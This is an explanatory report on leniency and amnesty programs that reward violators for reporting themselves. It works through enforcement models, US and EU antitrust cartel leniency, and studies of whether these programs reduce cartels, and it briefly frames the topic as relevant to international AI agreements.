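# Leniency and Amnesty for Self-Reporting, and Their Use in International AI Agreements

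## Why would anyone report their own violation?

A leniency program is a standing rule that reduces or cancels the penalty for violators that report themselves and meet set conditions. Competition authorities use such programs to break up price-fixing cartels, environmental agencies offer smaller fines to polluters that come forward, and export control and sanctions offices give credit for disclosure. In the United States, the first company or individual to report its part in an antitrust cartel can avoid prosecution if it cooperates and meets certain other conditions, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*. Leniency is also worth considering for international agreements on artificial intelligence, because a company or government that broke one might be the only one to know of the breach.

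In practice, people use "leniency", "amnesty" and "immunity" loosely. The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, since rescinded, defined leniency as not charging a firm criminally, and noted that the policy was also called an amnesty or immunity policy. The terms are more useful with separate meanings. Immunity is full release from a penalty, as opposed to a reduction. An amnesty is a one-time offer of leniency for past violations, open for a limited period. A leniency program stays open, so someone deciding whether to break a rule can count on it being available later.

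Voluntary self-disclosure means reporting one's own violation before the authority learns of it and without a legal duty to do so. Under the US sanctions rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the report had to arrive before any federal, state or local agency discovered the violation or a substantially similar one. Under a separate Treasury regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a report does not count as voluntary if the law already required it, if it responds to a subpoena, if an official suggested it, or if an employee reports the company without senior management's authorization.

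Confessing a violation differs from reporting an accident. A chemical plant that took every precaution the law requires and still had a spill may have broken no rule. If so, it faces no penalty for leniency to reduce, but it might still stay quiet for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits. Lawmakers often deal with accidents by imposing a duty to report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that American law punishes the failure to report a release of hazardous substances separately from the release itself, and that hit-and-run statutes generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. Some laws penalize the harm however careful the firm was, and the reasoning about confession then applies to accidents too.

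### The basic model

In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), the fine for a violation is $1,000 and a violator who keeps quiet has a 10% chance of being caught, so keeping quiet costs $100 on average. If the fine for those who report themselves is $99, a violator does slightly better by reporting. The lower fine deters violations almost as well, because someone deciding whether to break the rule now faces a certain fine of $99 instead of an average of $100.

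Kaplow and Shavell had worked out the general case a decade earlier. Write F for the full penalty, p for the detection probability (the chance that the violation comes to light if the violator stays silent) and s for the reduced penalty that a self-reporter pays. Silence costs pF on average, so a violator who cares only about average costs reports if

s ≤ pF.

A person who would gain b from a violation commits it if b is at least as large as the smaller of s and pF, because that is the violation's expected cost. If the authority sets s equal to pF, allowing self-reporting doesn't change who commits violations, but it saves the authority money by reducing the number of examinations. For example, if the authority oversees 1,000 firms, of which 300 are violators, and examines a random fifth of them, it makes 200 examinations without self-reporting. With self-reporting, the 300 violators come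 forward and it examines a fifth of the remaining 700, which is 140.

All 140 of those examinations are of innocent firms. The authority still has to carry them out, because the guilty confess only when they might otherwise be examined. With F at 100 and p at 0.2, violators will accept a reduced penalty of up to 20. If examinations lapse and p drops to 0.1, they will accept only up to 10.

Self-reporting has benefits besides saving examinations. A violator who reports pays a known sum instead of risking a much larger one, so a violator who dislikes risk will report even if that sum is somewhat above pF. Early reports can also limit the damage, for example by alerting the authorities to a toxic leak in time to contain it.

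Arun Malik independently reached similar results in a 1993 article on pollution control, but was less optimistic about the costs. Cohen (1998) summarizes the finding in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*. For a given level of effort by the firm, self-reporting means fewer audits but more frequent penalties. It saves money when audits are expensive, when the highest feasible fine is low, or when the regulator wants a high level of effort. It tends to cost more when penalties are expensive to collect or when the regulator's monitoring is extremely accurate.

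Kaplow and Shavell's main model treats penalties as free to impose, but they add the cost later in the article. Suppose a violator is examined with probability p, an examination costs c, and collecting a penalty costs d. Each confession then saves pc in examination costs and adds (1 − p)d in collection costs. With p at 0.2 and c at 10, self-reporting lowers enforcement costs only if d is below 2.5.

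How much work a confession saves also depends on how the authority finds violations. When the police are looking for the culprit in a known crime, one confession ends the search. But a driver who confesses to speeding saves a roadside officer almost no work, since the officer still has to watch for other speeders.

A violator might also confess to something small to draw attention away from something large. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several acts of different gravity. In the best scheme, the authority still examines those who confess to minor acts, though less often than those who confess to nothing. If the maximum penalty is 100, and the reduced penalty is 20 for the gravest act and 5 for a minor one, their formula gives a 20% chance of examination for those who report nothing, about 16% for those who report the minor act, and zero for those who report the gravest. A firm guilty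 of the gravest act that admitted only the minor one would pay 5 and run a 16% risk of paying another 95. Its average penalty would be 20, the same as if it had confessed to the gravest act.

### What exposure costs beyond the penalty

In the model, every violator confesses, but real violators often do not. Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The penalty reduction may be too small to make confessing worthwhile. They thought this was often the case in practice, because reductions were modest even where the chance of punishment was well below 100%. Some violators underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, while others know that detection is unlikely in their own case. Still others do not know they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may not realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

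Companies also weigh costs that F, p and s do not capture, such as bad publicity. Treasury & Risk's *Many Firms Loath to Report Bribery* (2012) described companies that rooted out wrongdoing, improved their compliance programs and told nobody, because they assumed the credit for self-reporting would not make up for the penalties and negative publicity. The United States had resolved 50 corporate foreign bribery cases since 2008, and none of the ten largest settlements had involved a voluntary disclosure. This does not show that disclosure was rare, since firms that disclosed may have settled for smaller sums, as they would under a working leniency policy. The account of the companies' reasoning is better evidence that something besides the fine kept them from reporting.

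This report extends Kaplow and Shavell's model with two quantities that are not in their article. Let L be what a violator loses from exposure beyond the official penalty through, for example, damages claims, lost trust or revealed secrets. Let V be the value of continuing undetected, if the violation is ongoing and still profitable.

A violator that reports pays s, suffers L and gives up V, so reporting costs s + L + V. A silent violator loses nothing as long as nobody finds out. With probability p somebody does, and the violator then pays F, suffers L and gives up V. Silence therefore costs p(F + L + V) on average. Reporting pays if

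s + L + V ≤ p(F + L + V),

which rearranges to

s ≤ pF − (1 − p)(L + V).

The last term arises because confession makes exposure certain. A violator who stays silent would still be exposed with probability p, so confessing raises that probability by 1 − p. The discount therefore has to offset (1 − p)(L + V) before reporting becomes worthwhile.

Suppose F = 100 and p = 0.2. If L + V is zero, the condition reduces to Kaplow and Shavell's, and s can be as high as 20. If L + V is 10, the violator loses another 8 by confessing, so s can be at most 12. If L + V is 30, the limit is 20 − 24 = −4, so even immunity is not enough and the authority would have to pay the violator to confess.

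In this example, no discount works once L + V exceeds 25, so the authority has to change something else. With L + V still at 30, increasing p from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the limit from −4 to 2.5. Lowering L + V to 20 instead, for instance by keeping the disclosure confidential, raises it to 4. Increasing the full penalty from 100 to 150 instead raises it to 6, if the violator can pay that much.

The formula makes several simplifications. It assumes that L is the same whether the violator confesses or is caught, but a confession might reduce the loss of trust or might give plaintiffs a ready-made case. It also assumes that detection eliminates all of V, although a violator caught late has already enjoyed part of it. Violators act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Cohen cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimate the chance that the government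 will monitor them, which would make them more willing to report than the true odds suggest. The authority doesn't always control p either, because a violator's accomplices might confess first.

### Violators who differ and violators who hide

Some violators are more likely to be caught than others, and Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, asks how the authority should respond. Suppose F is 100, L + V is zero, and there are two firms: a careless one with a 50% chance of detection and a careful one with a 10% chance. If they stay silent, the careless firm expects to pay 50 and the careful one 10. At a reduced penalty of 30, only the careless firm reports. To get both to report, the authority would have to lower the penalty to 10, a fifth of what the careless firm expected to pay.

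Innes argues that the best scheme aims to elicit reports only from violators with a sufficiently high risk of detection. Such a scheme can do good even if it saves the authority no money. If the violation does harm worth 30, the careless firm's expected penalty of 50 was too high, and a reduced penalty of 30 corrects it. The careful firm's incentives do not change.

The number of confessions a program receives can therefore overstate how much it adds to detection, because the reports come disproportionately from violators whom the authority had a good chance of catching anyway. Those with the best-hidden violations are the last to come forward.

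Hiding costs money, however, and a violator that confesses can stop paying for it. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes 2001) presents this as the first of two further advantages of self-reporting. The cost of future concealment goes on the right-hand side of the reporting condition, because only a violator that stays silent bears it. If keeping the secret would cost another 6, the limit in the hopeless case above rises from −4 to 2, so a reduced penalty of 2 is low enough. The effect is strongest early on, because only future costs count and a firm that has already built its false set of books saves nothing by confessing.

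Innes's second advantage is that the government can sometimes deter violations with less enforcement effort when violators aren't trying to avoid detection. The same reasoning complicates the advice to threaten silent violators with very heavy penalties. A larger penalty F raises the expected penalty pF if the probability of detection p stays the same, but it also gives violators more reason to conceal what they did, which lowers p. Cohen describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a regulator lowers its fines for this reason, accepting less compliance to get more reliable reports.

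### When leniency makes violation cheaper

The main objection to all this is that a discount on the penalty is a discount on the violation. People who expect to confess cheaply may break rules that they would otherwise have kept. The model shows when they are right to. With F = 100 and p = 0.2, and with the loss of L and V counted as part of what a violator pays, immunity has these effects:

| L + V | Expected cost of staying silent | Highest s at which reporting pays | Expected cost of violating once immunity is on offer |
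|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 30 | 26 | none (−4) | 26 |

Whenever the authority sets s below the limit in the third column, deterrence falls by exactly the difference. In the first row, immunity reduces the expected cost of the violation to zero. In the second, it cuts that cost from 22 to 10, whereas a reduced penalty of 12 would also have led the violator to confess but kept the cost at 22. In the last row, nobody accepts the offer, so it has no effect on deterrence.

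The right discount also shrinks as investigators gather evidence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model it equals (1 − p)F, where p is the probability of being caught and F is the fine. With a fine of 100, the discount is 80 when p is 0.2 and only 10 once the evidence raises p to 0.9. A violator who could wait until then and still get the discount of 80 would pay 20 instead of an expected 90. Disclosure rules therefore require violators to report before the agency discovers the violation on its own.

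Timing rules do not remove the problem entirely, because violators learn things that the authority cannot see. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, model a violator who learns the chance of detection only after the act. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, with F at 100 and L + V at zero. Silence costs 30 on average, so a reduced penalty of 30 seems to preserve deterrence. But the violator will confess and pay 30 only if the chance is 50%, and will otherwise stay silent at an expected cost of 10. The average penalty is then 20, which reduces deterrence by a third. Feess and Walzl find that when such risks are spread evenly over a range, the best discount shrinks as the range widens. For other distributions, some effects favor a larger discount and others a smaller one.

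In general, a leniency offer can't increase the penalty that violators expect if F and p stay fixed, because they can always refuse the offer. At best, it leaves deterrence unchanged. For leniency to reduce violations, the authority has to use the money it saves to raise p, or combine the discount with a heavier penalty for violators who don't report.

An authority may instead inspect less. Kaplow and Shavell found that the best detection probability could be higher or lower with self-reporting than without it. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) models industries with a limited number of competitors. In the model, self-reporting always raises social welfare but does not always raise compliance. When audits cost the same for firms of any size, the best policy with self-reporting brings more compliance in sufficiently competitive markets and less in concentrated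 ones. When audits cost more for larger firms, the pattern reverses.

Welfare can rise while compliance falls because these models count the violator's gain as a gain to society. That is defensible for much pollution, which is a by-product of useful work and which the law should prevent only when the harm exceeds the benefit. Cohen contrasts it with violent assault, which society would not condone whatever the offender gained. For a prohibition of that second kind, lost deterrence is a loss, and only the harm that an early report prevents can justify a penalty below the limit. Cohen summarizes a similar argument by Heyes about accidental discharges, where cleaning up tends to alert the authorities, so fear of the fine delays the clean-up. Heyes would keep the maximum fine for firms that stay silent and give self-reporters a larger reduction the longer the pollutant persists.

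## How does antitrust leniency get cartel members to confess?

Kaplow and Shavell's violators act alone and fear only the authority, but cartel members also have to fear one another. A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree not to compete. They might fix prices, divide up customers, or rig bids by deciding in advance who will win a contract. Customers see only a high price, which could equally come from high costs or strong demand. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes an Oklahoma case in which a jury convicted a company and two individuals who sold erosion control for road building. They and their competitors had divided contracts by region, and had bid deliberately high or not at all to let the chosen firm win. According to the indictment, the scheme lasted more than five years and targeted over $100 million in publicly funded contracts.

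No court will enforce a cartel agreement, so the members have to enforce it themselves. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, traces the weaknesses of cartels to this fact. Each member could make quick money by secretly undercutting the agreed price, so the others watch for cheating and threaten to answer it with a price war. The threat works only if the members expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. Their meetings and monitoring also leave every member with evidence against the rest, and a leniency program gives one of them a reason to hand it to the authorities.

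### Two firms and one immunity

Suppose a cartel has two members, and each will earn another 40 if the cartel continues. The fine is 100, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel on its own. Only the first firm to report gets immunity. If both report, each is equally likely to be first. For simplicity, assume that the firms keep their 40 if the authority discovers the cartel on its own, but that a confession ends the cartel before either firm earns anything more.

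If both stay silent, each can expect 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 30. The other outcomes for a firm are as follows:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 30 | −100 |
| Firm reports | 0 | −50 |

A firm that is sure of its partner stays silent, because 30 is better than zero. A firm that expects betrayal reports, because an even chance of a fine is better than a certain one. Let q be the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that its partner will report. Silence is then worth 30(1 − q) − 100q and reporting is worth −50q, so silence pays only while

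30(1 − q) > 50q,

which means while q is below 0.375. If the fine is 200, shared silence is worth only 20 and coming second costs twice as much. The condition becomes 20(1 − q) > 100q, and the threshold falls to about 0.17.

A lone violator in the same position would not confess even for immunity, because staying silent would be worth 30 to it. Immunity can be enough to make a firm with a partner confess. Suspicion also reinforces itself, because a firm that thinks its partner is losing confidence has more reason to report first, and the partner knows this.

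### The American policy since 1978

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice introduced its first leniency program in 1978, but kept wide discretion over who would benefit. It received about one application a year, and none led it to an international cartel or a large domestic one. Spagnolo blames the resulting uncertainty. In the two-firm example, if the first firm to report had only a 50% chance of receiving immunity, silence would be the better choice until q reached 0.76.

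In 1993 the Division made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation, if the company met the program's other conditions. It also opened the program more clearly to companies that came forward after an investigation had begun, as long as the Division did not yet have enough evidence to convict them. In 1994 it let individuals apply on their own. A manager's application protects only that manager, so a company now has to worry that its own staff, as well as its partners, will report the cartel. Spagnolo reports that applications rose more than tenfold after these changes, though fines and prison sentences also grew.

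In April 2022, the Division began requiring leniency applicants to report promptly after discovering a violation. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy, Highlighting Prompt Reporting Requirement* (2022) advised companies to check whether their compliance programs could find and report violations fast enough. Jonathan Kanter, the head of the Division, warned of "severe consequences" for companies that "sit on their hands", according to Crowell & Moring's *More Boxes to Check for Leniency Applicants* (2022). The Division also moved the policy into the Justice Manual, the public handbook for federal prosecutors. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, explain that it did so partly to make clear that the changes would last.

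Without a promptness rule, a company that discovers its own involvement in a cartel can keep collecting the profits and confess only when a partner or an investigator seems about to act. The rule makes waiting risky, but it also leaves a company that has already waited too long with little to gain by confessing. The word "promptly" also brings back some of the discretion that the 1993 revision removed.

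The Division has since given companies another reason to hurry by offering rewards to individual whistleblowers. Under a program announced in July 2025, whistleblowers can receive 15% to 30% of the money collected if their information leads to criminal recoveries of at least $1 million. In January 2026 the Division announced the first award, $1 million for a tip about bid rigging in online used-car auctions. In a March 2026 speech, *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, Glad told defense lawyers that companies now race against insiders as well as each other. Automatic immunity is available only if the Division hasn't already heard about the cartel from someone else, so one employee's tip can make a company ineligible.

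In the two-firm example, rewards like these raise the chance of detection from outside. If that chance rises from 10% to 20%, the value of shared silence falls from 30 to 20, and the threshold for q falls from 0.375 to 0.29.

Companies that fix prices through shared software may be especially exposed. In a later speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad pointed out that only a handful of executives might know about a traditional cartel, whereas engineers, data scientists, product managers and salespeople can all see how a pricing tool works. Glad warned that spending weeks in committee meetings about whether to confess had become dangerous. Morrison Foerster reports that by September 2026 the advice was to request a place in the queue at the first sign of wrongdoing, before finishing an internal investigation.

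In March 2026, the US Department of Justice adopted a general policy on corporate self-reporting that excludes antitrust crimes. A company that has committed both fraud and price fixing can now seek leniency for the price fixing and use the general policy for the fraud. Glad presented this as an advantage because it lets a company resolve all its criminal exposure together.

### The European notice

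The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, published its first leniency notice in 1996. According to *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003), a firm that revealed a cartel before an investigation opened could have its fine reduced by 75% to 100%. If an investigation had opened but had not yet produced sufficient grounds for a case, the reduction was 50% to 75%. Partial cooperation, such as not contesting the facts, earned 10% to 50%. Applicants could not know in advance where in the range their reduction would fall. Spagnolo considers the notice not very effective because of this uncertainty, and because fines had been low and the Commission could not send anyone to prison.

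In 2002 the European Commission made immunity almost automatic for the first firm to bring valuable information. A firm that applied before an investigation needed only enough evidence for the Commission to carry one out. Once an investigation had begun, the firm needed enough evidence for the Commission to establish a violation. The current notice, from 2006, keeps immunity for the first firm and offers fine reductions to later firms that add significant evidence: 30% to 50% for the first of these, 20% to 30% for the next, and up to 20% for the rest.

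These reductions give the Commission corroborating evidence, but they also lower the fine for a firm that fails to report first. In the two-firm example, suppose the second firm to report, or a firm that cooperates after its partner has reported, gets 30% off its fine. Silence is then the better choice until q reaches 0.46, instead of 0.375. With 50% off, the threshold rises to 0.55. The American policy gives leniency only to the first company, but the difference is smaller in practice because US courts can reduce the sentences of latecomers that cooperate.

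The two systems also treat ringleaders differently. The US policy excludes an applicant that coerced others into the cartel or was clearly its leader or originator. The Commission denies immunity only to firms that coerced others. Spagnolo prefers the European rule in two respects: cartel members cannot trust even the ringleader to keep quiet, and a firm that is unsure whether it counts as the ringleader is not deterred from applying. The American exclusion makes more sense where prosecutors need witnesses who can convince a jury.

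### From marker to final letter

An American leniency application starts with a marker, which is a dated place in the queue. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, the applicant has to identify itself, say that it has found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, describe the general nature of the conduct, and name the industry, product or service. While it holds the marker, no other applicant can get one for the same conspiracy. A company can therefore secure its place as soon as it finds some evidence, and build the full case later by interviewing staff and searching files.

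The applicant then supplies enough evidence to receive a conditional leniency letter. It must admit wrongdoing as a company, since isolated confessions by employees do not count, and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also use its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance program. Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues (2025), in *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*, report that applicants must now also testify before grand juries and at trial. The Division normally issues the final letter only after any prosecutions of the other members are over, so an applicant that stops cooperating before then can still lose its immunity. According to the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy*, the Division judges each application under the version of the policy in force when the applicant received its marker, so stricter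 rules adopted later do not apply to it.

Executives often decide whether a company confesses, and in the United States those who took part in the cartel can go to prison for up to ten years. If the company reports before an investigation and qualifies, its current directors, officers and employees escape charges as long as they cooperate. If it reports later, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division decides whether to protect them. Executives who took part therefore have a personal reason to have the company apply early.

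Victims can still sue a company that has immunity from prosecution. American law lets them claim three times their losses and collect the whole amount from any one member of the cartel. Congress reduced this risk for leniency recipients in the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA). A leniency recipient that also cooperates with the plaintiffs owes only the actual damages from its own sales, plus costs and interest. If two firms each overcharged their customers by 10, either could have faced claims of 60 before the Act. The Act limits the leniency recipient's share to 10 and leaves the other firm liable for the remaining 50.

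In the two-firm example, assume that each firm, once exposed, pays only its own customers, at triple damages of 30. Reporting then brings lawsuits that a firm would probably have escaped by staying silent, which raises the threshold for q from 0.375 to 0.53. If leniency cuts the applicant's damages to 10, the threshold falls back to 0.38. ACPERA thus lowers L, the cost of exposure beyond the official penalty, but only for the firm that reports first.

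Under the Division's Leniency Plus policy, a company that is too late for leniency in one market can reveal a cartel in another and get immunity for the second cartel and a smaller fine for the first. An investigation of one product can therefore lead to confessions about several. A company that knew about a second cartel and kept quiet risks a heavier penalty if the Division discovers that cartel.

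### Leniency after an investigation opens

Motta and Polo argue for offering leniency even after an investigation has begun. Deterrence arguments from single-violator models suggest ending it at that point, since the discount should shrink as investigators gather evidence. In Motta and Polo's model, the authority reviews each industry with some probability in every period. If a cartel member confesses, conviction is certain and the case ends at once. Otherwise, the authority needs another period to try to prove guilt and may fail. Convicted firms compete for a single period and then go back to colluding. As part of their cartel agreement, the members plan either to all confess as soon as a review begins or to all say nothing.

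Suppose the authority reviews one industry in five, proves half its cases without a confession, and imposes a fine of 100. Before a review, a cartel member expects to pay 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. Once the review has begun, the expected fine is 50. Leaving aside lost profits, a reduced fine of 30 for confessing is attractive only after the review begins. The drawback is that firms planning to accept the reduced fine expect to pay only 0.2 × 30 = 6 when they form the cartel. To bring that back to 10, the authority would have to review one industry in three. Confessions shorten its cases, which may free enough time for the extra reviews.

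Motta and Polo find that the best policy includes leniency if the authority has too few resources to prevent collusion outright, because the benefits then outweigh the lost deterrence. An authority with more resources could do without leniency, while one with very few could not threaten firms with a high enough chance of conviction to make any of them confess. The result also depends on the authority using the time it saves to open new cases.

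Their model also implies, less plausibly, that leniency offered only before an investigation has no effect. Spagnolo attributes this result to the assumption that a firm which abandons the cartel and undercuts its partners can neither report them nor be fined for its past conduct. In reality, such a firm is still guilty and can gain a great deal by confessing when it leaves.

The two-firm example gives another reason to keep the leniency offer open. Once the chance of detection without a confession exceeds 40%, shared silence is worth less than zero, and each firm does better by reporting, regardless of what its partner does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects both confess although both would have been better off if neither had. Prosecutors can exploit it only if leniency is still available at that point.

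### Distrust as a deterrent

Spagnolo considers preventing new cartels more important than getting confessions from existing ones. A cartel has to be profitable, and it has to be stable, meaning that no member would rather betray it. Traditional enforcement makes cartels less profitable. In the two-firm example, outside detection alone would make the cartel unprofitable only if the fine exceeded 400. Leniency makes cartels less stable, and can break up the same cartel with a fine of 100 if the firms distrust each other enough. Firms that foresee this may never form the cartel.

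Leniency also helps a firm that wants to cheat on the cartel. A firm that secretly cuts its price risks retaliation from its partners and a fine for its past collusion. Leniency lets it avoid or reduce that fine by reporting the cartel while it takes the extra sales. Spagnolo identifies another effect when repeat offenders face heavier penalties. A cartel's harshest punishment for cheating is a ruinous price war, but its members will fight one only if they expect profitable collusion to resume afterwards. A report makes renewed collusion riskier and less profitable, so they cannot credibly threaten as severe a price war.

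Leniency is meant to set each cartel member's interest against the group's, so Spagnolo's model favors giving the whole benefit to the first firm to report, and even paying it a reward out of the other members' fines. The reward must be smaller than the total of those fines, or a cartel could make money by having its members take turns confessing. In the model, such a reward could deter cartels completely with finite fines and no inspections. This is a theoretical limit that assumes firms are calculating, know the offer exists and believe the authority will honor it. Spagnolo therefore wants leniency rules to be public, predictable and well advertised to business managers, because a secret offer might win a confession but could not make partners suspicious of each other.

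### How leniency can backfire

A leniency discount that is too small can make collusion easier than no discount at all. *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation and the Cartel Price Path* (Chen and Harrington, 2007) finds this in a model where a cartel's pricing affects its chance of detection. In the same model, full leniency for the first firm makes collusion harder. A partial discount lowers what members expect to pay if the cartel collapses, but gives each firm little reason to report. In the two-firm example, if the first to report paid 60 instead of nothing, silence would be the better choice until q reached 0.82. Programs can avoid this problem by giving full immunity to the first applicant and much less to the others.

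Another danger is that criminals may use the threat of reporting to hold each other to a deal. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2006), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, study one-time exchanges such as bribery, where one side has to perform first. Say a company bribes an official for a permit worth 30, with a fine of 100 and a 10% chance of detection. If the official takes the money and does nothing, a company without leniency can't believably threaten to report the bribe, because reporting would cost it 100 and silence costs only 10 on average. Immunity makes the threat believable, so the official delivers. Once the company has the permit, it keeps quiet, because silence is worth 20 on average and confessing would mean losing the permit. Leniency can therefore enable a deal that would otherwise have been too risky.

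In this example, the authority could prevent the deal by paying a reward of more than 20 for reporting. The company would then gain by confessing even after it had its permit, so the official would have no reason to trust it. Motta and Polo thought that rewarding firms that had colluded was generally politically unfeasible. The American whistleblower program avoids part of that problem by paying individuals instead of companies. Long-running cartels have less need for the threat of reporting, because their members can already punish each other with price wars.

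Firms that collude in several markets might also confess to a minor cartel to protect a major one. Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, show that linking leniency across products, as Leniency Plus does, can raise the chance of conviction in the first product investigated but lower it in later ones. Firms may then have reason to set up a sacrificial cartel in an unimportant product so that they have something to confess. The authority can respond with what Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti call cartel profiling, which means investigating the other products of firms it has caught colluding, much as Kaplow and Shavell would keep examining violators who admit only to minor acts. Profiling weakens the incentive to create sacrificial cartels, but it also makes conviction less likely in the first product, because a firm that confesses there draws attention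 to its other products.

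## Has antitrust leniency produced more confessions and fewer cartels?

Leniency programs have produced confessions. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the US Antitrust Division, said in 2000 that leniency had exposed more international cartels in five years than all the Division's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*). In Europe, confessions became the main source of cases. *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2022) traces how the European Commission's cartel cases began. Where no firm received leniency, the Commission had started 72% of the cases itself, and most of the others came from complaints. Where at least one firm received it, 51% of cases began with a confession under the 1996 program, 72% under the 2002 version and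 94% under the 2006 version.

Some of those cartels would have come to light anyway, and others had already ended when a member confessed. Finding out whether leniency has reduced the number of cartels is even harder, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden.

### What the number of discoveries reveals

A hypothetical country has 120 cartels. Each year the authority discovers 10% of them, another 10% fall apart unnoticed, and 24 new ones form, so the total stays at 120. The authority announces 12 discoveries a year.

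A leniency program then doubles the chance of discovery to 20%. In the first year, discoveries rise to 24. If new cartels keep forming at the old rate, the total gradually falls to 80 and discoveries settle at 16 a year, still more than before. But if the program also discourages some firms from colluding, so that only 18 cartels form each year, the total falls to 60 and discoveries return to 12 a year, the same number as before the program even though there are half as many cartels.

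Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this kind of jump and fall in discoveries of cartels, using the 207 that American prosecutors found between 1985 and 2005. Miller estimated how the number of discoveries changed with the leniency program, controlling for economic growth, fines, the Justice Department's budget and the passage of time. According to Borrell and colleagues, discoveries peaked after the program began and then fell back to their earlier level. Miller concluded that the results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

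Discoveries could also jump and then fall if the new policy set off a rush of confessions and the chance of discovery then fell back to 10%, but in that case the number of cartels would eventually recover. Miller's model rules this out only to the extent that its assumptions hold. The data also come from one country with one major reform, at a time when fines and prison sentences were growing. Miller suggested that comparing countries that introduced leniency at different times would give firmer results.

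### What the length of cartels reveals

Harrington and Chang showed in a 2009 model how researchers could also learn something about hidden cartels from how long the discovered ones lasted. Suppose half of all cartels are fragile and last 3 years, while the other half are sturdy and last 11, for an average of 7. A leniency program makes betrayal more tempting, and the fragile cartels collapse at once. The cartels the authority discovers next are all sturdy, so their average duration rises to 11 years. Over time, the program also shortens the lives of the sturdy cartels, perhaps to 4 years, and the average falls.

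A short-run rise therefore suggests that the program has made detection more likely. The long-run fall is less certain even if the program works, because fragile cartels no longer form and their absence keeps the average up. The inference also assumes that the cartels an authority discovers resemble those it misses.

Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, applied this idea to 126 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered. Zhou sorted them by when they formed and when they ended, using the starting dates of the 1996 and 2002 leniency programs as the dividing lines. Their average lengths, in months, were as follows:

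| | Ended before July 1996 | Ended July 1996 to February 2002 | Ended after February 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed before July 1996 | 82 | 101 | 190 |
| Formed July 1996 to February 2002 | – | 27 | 47 |
| Formed after February 2002 | – | – | 31 |

Cartels that formed before a leniency program and ended under it had lasted longer than those that ended before the program began, and cartels formed under a program lasted a much shorter time. Harrington and Chang's model predicts this pattern for a successful policy. Only five cartels in the sample had formed after February 2002, too few for a reliable long-run estimate, so Zhou added American data that included 40 cartels formed after the 1993 reform.

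Sorting cartels this way can produce the same pattern even when leniency does nothing. Suppose that every year one cartel forms that will last 2 years and another that will last 12. A leniency program with no effect begins, and ten years later researchers examine every cartel that has ended. Those that ended before the program began lasted 7 years on average. Those that were running when it began averaged about 10, because a long cartel is far more likely than a short one to be running on any given date. Those that formed afterwards lasted only 2, because none of the long ones has ended yet.

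Zhou's table has this problem. A cartel that formed before July 1996 and ended after February 2002 must have lasted at least 67 months. A cartel that formed after February 2002 could have lasted at most 73 months, because Zhou excluded cartels that ended after the beginning of April 2008. Zhou's statistical model adjusts for industry, economic conditions and the number of firms, but not for these limits on duration. It estimates that the risk of an older cartel ending at any given age was about 35 times lower under the 2002 program than before leniency existed. That effect is hard to believe, and the sorting probably accounts for a good part of it.

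*Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. The European Union introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain in 2008, so for twelve years purely Spanish cartels had no program of their own. The study could therefore compare changes in one jurisdiction with changes in the other, which helps to separate the effect of leniency from other developments of the period. Its 227 cases include 52 cartels that formed and ended before leniency was available to them and did not benefit from it later. Those 52 lasted 7.0 years on average. Cartels already running when a program began lasted about 98% longer than those 52 (6.8 more years), while cartels formed under a program were about 57% shorter (4.0 fewer years).

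They still sorted the cartels by whether each was running when the program began. As a check, they removed older cartels that had lasted longer than any new one could have by the end of the data, which was 22 years in the European Union and 10 in Spain. The results held. This deals with part of the objection, but a cartel that lasted 15 years was still much more likely to be running in 1996 than one that lasted 3. The Spanish data also included very few cartels that had formed and ended since 2008.

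The Korean evidence is mixed. Borrell and colleagues describe Choi and Hahn's analysis of 619 cartels, which found that discovered cartels had lasted longer soon after leniency began, but shorter later. The long-run effect is the one that would indicate fewer cartels. Feinberg and colleagues studied 388 Korean cartels and found a similar short-run effect, but a smaller, mixed long-run effect.

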